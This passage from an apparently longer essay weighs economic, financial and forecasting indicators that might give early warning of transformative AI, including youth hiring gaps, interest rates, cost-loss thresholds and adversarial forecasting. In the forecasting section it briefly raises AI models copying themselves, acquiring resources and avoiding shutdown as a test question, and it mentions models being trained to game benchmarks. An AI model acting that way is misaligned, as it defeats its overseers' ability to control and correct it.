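The size of the gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data showed a gap of 13 points, while a large national survey showed only 2, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services and differed mostly in education, health and public administration. The payroll sample contains too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and say they have not shown that AI caused the gap.

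In *Generative AI*, French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted permanent contracts rather than people in work. By March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But departures had also fallen, by 23 percent and 6 percent. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the difference in hiring shrinks with age.

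Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, with 200 joining and 200 leaving each year. After the French changes, 144 join and 154 leave, so the workforce shrinks by ten. A journalist could accurately report either a 28 percent fall in hiring or a 1 percent fall in employment.

Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. This doesn't contradict their finding on occupations. Total employment includes older workers, and firms that were already doing well may have adopted AI sooner, which would hide any job losses it caused.

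Statistics Canada was more sceptical. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a study in which the agency suggests that young people may be finding it harder to get a job, but that AI is not necessarily to blame. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), which is good evidence that something besides AI is hurting young workers. But AI could also have contributed if hiring fell further in the exposed jobs. In France, hiring fell in the least exposed jobs as well. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown whatever the exposure. The American payroll data also show overall growth, but figures for all ages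 can easily hide a change among the youngest workers.

Using Canada's Labour Force Survey, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers left or lost jobs at similar rates regardless of exposure. It measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so some of the change may be unrelated to generative AI.

Swedish registers cover the whole workforce, so they avoid an unrepresentative sample. A study described in AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* compared jobs within the same employer and found a relative fall of 6.5 percent in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI by June 2025. This method excludes shocks that hit a whole firm, so it also misses jobs lost because AI made a firm uncompetitive.

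The studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In the United States, France and Sweden, firms have cut back on young people in jobs exposed to AI more than on other workers. It is still unclear how much of this AI caused, and DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) argues that too little time has passed, and too few firms have adopted AI, to measure its total effect. The most suggestive evidence may come from computer programming, where INSEE finds that employment is falling in the United States and France while the value of output rises, although a weak economy would normally lower both.

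Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their figures every month on a public website, so the youth gap already works like an indicator, though it has no threshold. They changed their main measure this year. The gap for July 2025 was 13 percent under the old measure and is 15 percent under the new one. They published both figures and explained the change, which WHO failed to do when it edited its description of a pandemic.

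### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for something much larger than a change in hiring. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked what the statistics would show if growth were about to accelerate without limit because computers could replace labour. He used a standard model of production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (including computers and software), *L* is labour, and ρ measures how easily capital replaces labour. If owners earn what their capital adds to output, their share of income is α(K/Y)^ρ. Suppose that share starts at 40 percent and the ratio of capital to output doubles. If ρ is 0.25, the share rises to 48 percent and will keep rising towards 100 percent as capital accumulates. If ρ is −0.25, the share falls to 34 percent, because labour becomes the scarce input and limits growth.

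If ρ is positive, capital's share of income should rise, capital should grow faster than output, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Productivity growth should speed up. Wage growth should too, because each worker would use more and more machinery, even as labour's share of income shrank. Consumers must also spend a growing share of their budgets on information goods as these get cheaper. Otherwise most spending goes to services that improve slowly, such as care for the elderly, and these services drag down overall growth.

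Two of Nordhaus's seven tests were positive because capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising. The other five, including those on productivity and wages, were negative. He extrapolated the trends from the positive tests and estimated that a singularity was about a century away.

His data came from before generative AI, but the two tests easiest to update would probably give the same results today. Labour's share of income is still falling, and productivity is growing at its usual rate. The extrapolation is the weak part of his argument, because it assumes that the trends will continue at their old pace, and a singularity is by definition a break from that pace. If most of the tests turned positive together, the result would be hard to dismiss, but it would come after the acceleration had already begun.

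### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets look ahead, so they might give an earlier signal. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple version of the standard theory,

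r = d + γg + x

where *d* is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *d* at 1 percent, γ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If investors came to expect growth of 10 percent, it would be 11 percent. If they kept expecting 2 percent growth but feared a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8 percent.

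In January 2023, the real interest rate on thirty-year US government bonds was about 1.5 percent. Chow and his co-authors concluded from this low rate that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. This indicator is appealing because anyone can check it daily, and moving the bond market to fake a signal would be extremely expensive.

One objection to using interest rates as an indicator is that investors who expect transformative AI may not trade enough to correct the price. A trader who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect the winnings, and one who correctly bets on enormous growth is paid when everyone already has plenty of money. Such bets are also risky because bond prices could take decades to adjust. Another objection is that expecting transformative AI could push rates down by making people save more, since workers might put money aside if they fear losing their jobs.

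*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and finds that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Better AI seems unlikely to have made them expect less growth, unless each release fell short of what they had hoped for.

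Real rates also respond to government debt, central bank policy and the AI companies' own borrowing. By mid-2025 the thirty-year real rate was about a percentage point higher than in January 2023, and any of these factors could explain the increase. A rise to 6 or 7 percent without a debt crisis would deserve attention. A low rate shows only that investors are not expecting a transformation, and most of them know no more about unreleased models than anyone else.

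### Warning or confirmation

Economic statistics can give an early warning only if AI changes the economy slowly. Investment and hiring would then change years before output, giving governments time to respond. In the scenario described earlier, where research becomes ten times faster within seventeen months of full automation, a statistics office would publish only five or six quarterly productivity figures in that time. They might all look normal, because the change would be happening in a few companies that employ a tiny part of the workforce. Normal productivity figures should therefore never be taken as a sign that rapid change isn't happening.

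Economic statistics are still worth including because they persuade policymakers and people who are skeptical of benchmarks. Finance ministries and central banks already base decisions on output, hiring and interest rates, and their staff can check the calculations. Legislators pay attention to young constituents who cannot find jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that we can learn much about real work from exam results, should find a change in productivity more convincing than any benchmark, including tests built from paid work.

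Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology also expects it to replace some junior staff, as earlier software did, so for them the youth gap has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, even if AI caused all of it. They should be more surprised if employment among experienced workers began to fall in the same occupations while output kept rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already publish employment by age, so a designer could start watching for that now.

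## Setting thresholds: false alarms, misses and lead time

The American youth employment gap was about 19 percent in June 2026, but nobody has said how large it must be to justify a warning. A threshold of 20 percent might trigger one within months, perhaps only because of a weak economy. A threshold of 40 percent would avoid that false alarm but might trigger a warning too late, or never.

Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have studied how to set thresholds for predicting banking crises. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* illustrates the choice with a measure of excess debt in Britain, which had crises in 1991 and 2007. A threshold of 9 gives a warning before both, along with some false alarms. A threshold above 11.5 gives fewer false alarms but misses the 2007 crisis. Lowering the threshold below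 9 only adds false alarms. The choice between 9 and 12 depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Statisticians show this trade-off with an ROC curve, which plots, for every possible threshold, the share of events an indicator catches against the share of quiet periods in which it gives a false alarm. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. This area shows whether an indicator is useful, but not where to set the threshold.

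### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for that. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, and the event has probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. The precaution costs *C* whether or not the event happens, so it is worth taking when

p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, *C/L* is 60/600. The boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though up to nine in ten of his shouts might then be false alarms.

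For an AI precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the warning threshold is a probability of 5 percent. About 19 in 20 warnings issued near that threshold will be false alarms, even if the office has made no mistake. Warnings issued at higher probabilities will be right more often. If the office's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, slightly less than half of its warnings would be false. For a rare event, most of the probabilities will be near the bottom of that range, so the share of false warnings will be higher.

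The rule also works on a record of past warnings. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, scores such a record by adding *C* for every hit and every false alarm, and *L* for every miss, so a lower total is better. Suppose an indicator has given 100 readings, ten of them shortly before an event. A low threshold catches nine events with 30 false alarms, and a high one catches five with five false alarms. If *C* is 1 and *L* is 20, the low threshold totals 59 and the high one 110. If *L* is only 4, the totals are 43 and 30. The low threshold adds 29 warnings, of which four, or 14 percent, are correct. This share is above *C/L* in the first case (5 percent) but below it in the second (25 percent).

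Transformative AI has no such record, so designers have to estimate all three quantities by judgment. They can easily overestimate *L* by counting the whole loss instead of only the part the precaution would prevent. A precaution that would prevent half the damage needs twice the probability to justify it as one that would prevent all of it. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss, and assumes that a pause would prevent it, gets a threshold of zero, so the alarm would sound constantly and be useless as a warning.

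Different precautions also need different thresholds. Suppose drafting an emergency law costs 1, halting the training of new models costs 10, and each would prevent a loss of 20. The government should then start drafting when the probability of that loss reaches 5 percent, and halt training when it reaches 50 percent. This is a good reason to use several alert levels, as the scientists at Pinatubo did.

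### What happens when people stop listening

The rule assumes that everyone obeys a warning. The tornado studies suggest that false alarms make people somewhat less likely to act, so the threshold it gives may fail in practice. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the share of people who obey equals the threshold, so only 5 percent obey an office that warns at a 5 percent probability. If forecasts are spread evenly and *C/L* is 5 percent, the best threshold rises to 58 percent. At the time, Britain's Met Office was using 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather.

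An AI office should not copy that figure. Roulston and Smith chose their assumption about compliance for its simplicity, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. They also found that raising the threshold saves less than 5 percent of the expected cost when people are very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, as could well be the case for AI. Under those conditions, the office would almost never be sure enough to warn.

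Forecasters could publish probabilities and leave each user to apply their own cost-loss ratio (*C/L*), as *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) recommends to users of European weather forecasts. Officials at Pinatubo found probabilities hard to use, so an AI office would probably need to publish an alert level as well. It could also state beforehand how many of its lowest-level warnings it expects to be false. After ten warnings with no event, a critic could then compare the record with that forecast.

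### How much time a threshold leaves

A threshold also has to leave time to act. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, and the office sets the threshold at one eighth of the level it considers dangerous. The indicator takes three doublings, or 12 months, to go from the threshold to the dangerous level. If collecting and checking the reading takes three months and the response takes six, there are three months to spare.

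Now suppose the doubling time falls to two months just as the indicator crosses the threshold. The three doublings take six months, but measuring and acting still take nine, so the response arrives three months late. In general, if the response needs *T* months in total and the indicator doubles every *d* months, the threshold can be no higher than

dangerous level × 2^(−T/d)

| Doubling time | Time from one eighth to the dangerous level | Time to spare | Highest threshold that leaves nine months |
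|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 months | About 1/5 |
| 3 months | 9 months | None | 1/8 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months late | About 1/23 |

This kind of acceleration has already happened. METR first reported that time horizon doubled every seven months, and later gave a doubling time of 131 days. A designer who needed nine months of lead time and trusted the first figure would have set the threshold at 41 percent of the dangerous level. At the later rate, that threshold gives only five and a half months.

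Progress may also speed up gradually after the warning. In the earlier calculation of what could happen once AI does all AI research, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the first three take a little over nine months in total, so a response that needs nine months finishes about ten days before the third doubling is complete.

A threshold must therefore allow for faster growth than anyone has yet measured. But lowering it from an eighth to a twenty-third of the dangerous level would cause more false alarms, because the indicator would have many more chances to stall before reaching that level. Shortening the response time is often better. If the office measured monthly and the government had already drafted a law, measuring would take one month and acting three. A threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level would then be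 low enough even if the indicator doubled every two months.

### A rule for banks

Bank regulators have used a warning threshold with a planned response since 2010. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, created the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks must build up this extra capital when lending grows too fast, and can use it to absorb losses when the boom ends.

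The guide to setting it is the credit-to-GDP gap. A regulator divides all private debt, other than that of financial firms, by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer should be zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points and reach its usual maximum, 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. Between them,

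buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8

so a gap of 6 points calls for a buffer of 1.25 percent.

Banks get up to a year to raise the capital, so the committee wanted the gap to pass the lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. Britain's gap would have passed it in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis there, and would have reached 10 in 2006. But the gap would have missed Germany's 2007 crisis, because German banks lost their money abroad. Germany's gap was about −11 points in the year before. In the late 1990s the rule would have required extra capital in Germany, where banks then came under severe strain without a full crisis.

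This record makes the rule look better than it is, because the committee chose the thresholds after looking at the same crises. Still, when Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) compared six indicators across 26 countries in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, they found that the gap was the best single indicator for warnings two to five years ahead.

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) describes a "red" threshold chosen to catch at least two thirds of crises and a lower "amber" one chosen to catch at least 90 percent. As a rule of thumb, a crisis follows a red signal within three years only about half the time. This can be lower than the share of crises caught because that share doesn't account for false alarms.

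National authorities must calculate and publish the gap, but they do not have to follow it. They must use their judgment and explain what they decide. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) keeps that arrangement. Authorities need some discretion because the gap can mislead. It widens when GDP collapses, even if nobody is borrowing more, and it narrows during a long boom because the trend catches up with the debt. Similarly, an AI indicator that compared current progress with the recent average would stop giving warnings once rapid progress had become normal. Comparing progress with a fixed base period avoids this problem.

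Many regulators no longer wait for the signal before requiring a buffer. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that require, or plan to require, a buffer of 0.5 to 2 percent even when risks look ordinary. Their reasons include that they may not identify a growing risk in time and that some shocks, such as COVID-19, have nothing to do with lending. The paper also cites a Bank of England analysis finding that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007, so even a perfectly timed warning would have led to too small a response. The European Union's board for system-wide financial risk (ESRB, 2025) reported a suggestion that EU law should give the credit gap less prominence.

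Economists also still dispute the measure itself. *Measuring the Credit Gap* (Hamilton and Leff, 2020) argues that a simple five-year growth rate predicts crises more reliably than the credit gap does. If economists cannot settle on a formula with decades of data and dozens of crises to study, designers of AI indicators should not expect to. They can copy the regulators' fallback of keeping some precautions in place permanently.

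### A rule for recessions

The Sahm rule is simpler. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed it to detect American recessions sooner than the official announcement, which can come a year or more after a recession starts. Under the rule, as defined in *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024), a recession has begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months.

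The Sahm rule reading rose from 0.27 in February 2024 to 0.43 in June. In July the average unemployment rate reached 4.13 percent, against a low of 3.60, which made the reading 0.53. The rule triggered on 2 August, when the government published the figures, and share prices fell sharply. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Sahm was not concerned that the country was in recession at that moment. *The U.S. is 'uncomfortably close' to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator* (Anstey, 2024) reports that three days later she called the country "uncomfortably close" to one, but thought an immediate Federal Reserve response would be inappropriate.

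Sahm was right to doubt her own rule. The economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter, and by April 2026 the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. Sahm had given her reason in late 2023, before the rule was triggered, so she was not explaining away an unwelcome result after the fact. She wrote then that people were still returning to work after a long labour shortage. Unemployment can rise because more people are looking for jobs, even when employers are not cutting jobs.

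The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* points out that no theory explains why a rise of half a percentage point in the unemployment rate should mark a recession. The threshold fitted a small number of past cases, so it can fail when unemployment rises for a new reason. Any AI threshold fitted to a few earlier jumps in capability will be at least as fragile.

*Claudia Sahm on the risk of recession* (2024) argues that the rule would achieve more by preventing a recession than by predicting one. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates that September. But the rule had signalled that a recession had already started, so a later cut could not have affected whether the signal was correct.

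The rule also gives no early warning. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* notes that people generally design such rules to give no false alarms, which makes them useful for responding to a recession but much less useful for preventing one.

### Requiring indicators to agree

Sahm's rule might have done better with a second measure that distinguished a shortage of jobs from a surplus of job-seekers. The economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez built a version that also uses job vacancies. According to the encyclopedia article *Sahm rule*, their version usually triggers earlier and works for recessions back to 1930, whereas Sahm's works only back to the 1950s.

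How much a second or third indicator helps depends on whether the indicators go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose each of three AI indicators catches a real event 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet years. The table shows the combined results if their errors are independent, and how the false alarm rates change if half of each indicator's false alarms come from one shared cause, such as companies training their models to do well on tests.

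| Warn when | Events caught | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one crosses | 99.9% | 49% | 37% |
| Two cross | 97% | 10% | 13% |
| All three cross | 73% | 0.8% | 10% |

With independent errors, requiring all three to agree cuts false alarms from 20 percent to less than 1 percent. With the shared cause, it cuts them only to 10 percent, and the office misses more than a quarter of real events. Requiring only two to agree is then much better, because it catches nearly all real events with only slightly more false alarms.

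Most AI benchmarks rise together, so a designer would do better to combine a capability test, an audited record of how much research AI does, and a hiring figure from payroll records than to require three benchmarks to agree. Training a model for the benchmark could raise its score and a weak economy could reduce hiring, but neither alone could move all three measures.

Such different measures will not move at the same time. BIS had this problem when it combined debt with property prices, which tend to fall back towards their trend before a crisis. Its rule therefore counts a debt signal if property prices were above their own threshold at any time in the previous three years. An AI office could likewise treat each threshold crossing as valid for a year or two, because it would probably never warn if it required hiring and test scores to cross in the same quarter.

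### When the reading is uncertain

The Sahm rule signals a recession when its reading reaches 0.50. The reading for July 2024 was 0.53 using the published unemployment rate, which statisticians round to one decimal place. The commentator Mike Shedlock calculated the rate to three decimals and got a reading of 0.49, so the year's most widely reported recession signal depended on rounding.

BIS advises against giving much weight to whether an indicator is just above or just below its threshold, because the best threshold can vary by a few points depending on the method. This advice is easy to follow when the response is gradual. A credit gap of 2.1 points leads to a buffer of only 0.03 percent, so banks have little reason to argue that the true figure is 1.9. A rule that halts the training of new models at a single value gives those affected more reason to dispute the measurement, because a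 small difference can decide whether training stops.

If the response has to be all or nothing, the designer must decide whether to trigger it when the central estimate crosses the threshold or when the upper end of the range does. Under the cost-loss rule, the office should act once the probability that the true value has crossed reaches *C/L*. The true value has about a 50 percent chance of being above the central estimate, so waiting for the central estimate to cross makes sense when *C/L* is one half. It has a 2.5 percent chance of being above the top of a 95 percent range, so acting when the top crosses makes sense when *C/L* is one fortieth. For a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the office should act when the 95th percentile, which is near the top of the range, crosses the threshold.

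METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. If that is a 95 percent range, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly an 8 percent chance that the model had passed a threshold of 40 hours. If passing 40 hours makes the event certain, the office should warn at a *C/L* of 5 percent. If passing 40 hours gives the event only an even chance, as with the BIS thresholds, the probability of the event is about 4 percent and the office should wait.

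Using the upper end of the range also gives a company that wants to avoid a warning a reason to help the office measure more precisely, since a narrower range lowers the upper end. A rule based on the central estimate gives it no such reason. The choice matters in practice because Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, and METR's estimate for the company is close to that.

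When a test saturates, the upper end of the range is no longer meaningful, and every new model would set off the alarm. The office should say in advance what it will do in that case. It could hold the alert at a middle level, taking only precautions that require little effort, until it has a harder test.

An office could also require two readings in a row above the threshold, so that a single odd result doesn't trigger a warning. But if it measures quarterly, the second reading comes three months later, which would use up all the spare time in the four-month example. The office could instead issue a provisional warning after the first reading, start precautions that are easy to reverse, and confirm or withdraw the warning after the second.

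## Agreeing with sceptics in advance what would count

A second reading can confirm that an indicator has crossed its threshold, but it won't persuade anyone who never accepted the threshold. Before the first reading, a designer can ask these sceptics what result would change their minds. Those who name a result will find it harder to dismiss later. If a sceptic can't name one, any measurement is unlikely to persuade them, and it is useful to know that early.

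Researchers call the fuller version of this an adversarial collaboration. Opponents design a test together and write down beforehand which results would change each person's mind.

### A search for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

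The sceptics and the worried group disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

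The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and change someone's mind, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then scored the questions in two ways.

The first score, the value of information, measures how much someone expects an answer to shift her own belief. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance of some event at 35 percent. If the event happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. A question about this event would have ranked among the worried group's better ones, although the answer would give Alice only about 2 percent of the information she would get from knowing whether the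 catastrophe will happen. The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer an answer is likely to bring two people's beliefs.

The question that did best on this second score was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows how it would affect a typical pair, a sceptic and a worried participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

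| | Chance of catastrophe now | If testers find these abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

Blake thought the finding was 15 percent likely, and Yael thought it was 31.5 percent likely. Using a compromise probability of 22 percent to weight the two possible gaps gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues score on a logarithmic scale and estimate a slightly larger reduction, about 5 percent of the gap.

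If the abilities were found, Blake and Yael would disagree more. Their views would converge only if years passed without the abilities appearing and Yael became less worried.

The effect is so small partly because someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever moving above 1 percent. The two groups were also unsure about different things. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI seizing power. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which suggests that a designer should recruit a sceptic's trusted colleagues as well as the sceptic.

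An event can also surprise both sides without resolving their disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried participant gave 10 percent. AI has since proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But the median sceptic had said in 2023 that such a result would raise her estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

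These are the views of 22 people, and participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the forecasts. The study also scored its questions against catastrophe, which is harder to agree on than transformative AI. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions about timing could therefore work better than the questions about extinction did.

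### What forecasters do with surprises

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares outcomes with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks, and specialists had given it 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

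The institute found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so a designer cannot settle the argument about long-term danger by pointing to anyone's record. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they do not underestimate progress in every field.

The institute's newer project is a panel that answers questions about AI roughly every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved about a year later.

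In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier, which asked respondents to rate how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those are small changes after a year of surprises, but we cannot judge whether they were too small, because the panel had not said beforehand how much any particular result should change their answers.

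In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, experts on biological risk estimated that the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most did not expect this until 2030, but the institute reported that AI had already done it in early 2025. The experts had therefore committed to a fivefold increase in their estimate before they knew that the condition had been met.

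### What the two AI camps agreed on

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. That July, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, but they didn't find one. In November, the two sets of authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing what they agreed on.

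Events in 2026 have already tested some of the authors' predictions. They thought AI might beat the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has come close to a perfect score. They also thought AI would still fail at some mundane tasks in 2029, which fits Epoch AI's finding that no leading model met Epoch's standard for employees.

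Another prediction that both camps shared now looks wrong. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model working with no human input found the core of an algorithm that overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that theoretical computer science is mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that their argument concerns the slow feedback of the physical world. But the agreement did not define "new science", so nobody can say whether that reply interprets the prediction fairly or evades its failure. The failure also favours neither camp, since both made the prediction.

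Each camp has named something that would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view will have failed if strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, is developed and deployed within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, so its absence in 2035 would count heavily against the project's view. Neither condition works as a warning, because strong AGI would arrive together with the transformation, and the absence of recursive self-improvement could not be confirmed until 2035.

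The AI 2027 scenario is a poor substitute for a test. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario does not simply follow the most likely event at each point, because that would have made the story too uneventful. If a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in three years is 67 percent. Critics who count the details the scenario got wrong are therefore testing something that Lifland and his co-authors did not quite predict.

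The choice of measure also affects how accurate a forecast appears. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the authors estimated that events had moved about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, but that AI had boosted its own development by only 17 percent as much as they had predicted.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

A bet forces people to be more specific. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet on ten tasks between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. On the money alone, Brundage would need to be 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus,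 *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, put his chance at 17 percent.

Both men must accept the judges, who will rule after the deadline. The middle column below is an estimate of where each task stood in December 2026.

| Task | Can AI do it? | What the judges must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Probably | Whose sense of humour counts |
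| Answer questions about a new novel | Very probably | How many mistakes are too many |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Probably | Whether one invented fact means failure |
| Master almost any new video game within hours | Partly | Whether ARC-AGI-3's small games are enough |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably | How many briefs to check |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Doubtful | How to show that no bug exists |
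| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Unclear | A matter of taste |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Unclear | A matter of taste |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | Strong case | Whether mathematics counts |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong case | Whether AI succeeds on 20 papers out of 20 |

If the judges accept everything except the code, the book and the screenplay, Brundage loses by one task. The outcome may depend on these three tasks, which are the hardest to judge, and a close defeat would let both sides claim they had been right. The two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence but did not say what seven would mean.

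Still, much of the design is worth copying. They set a rough limit of $1 million in computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task, so that nobody can win with an extremely expensive demonstration. When a mathematician objected to the last task, they published a clearer version next to the original, though they left one number in the new version to be announced later.

### Berkeley Earth

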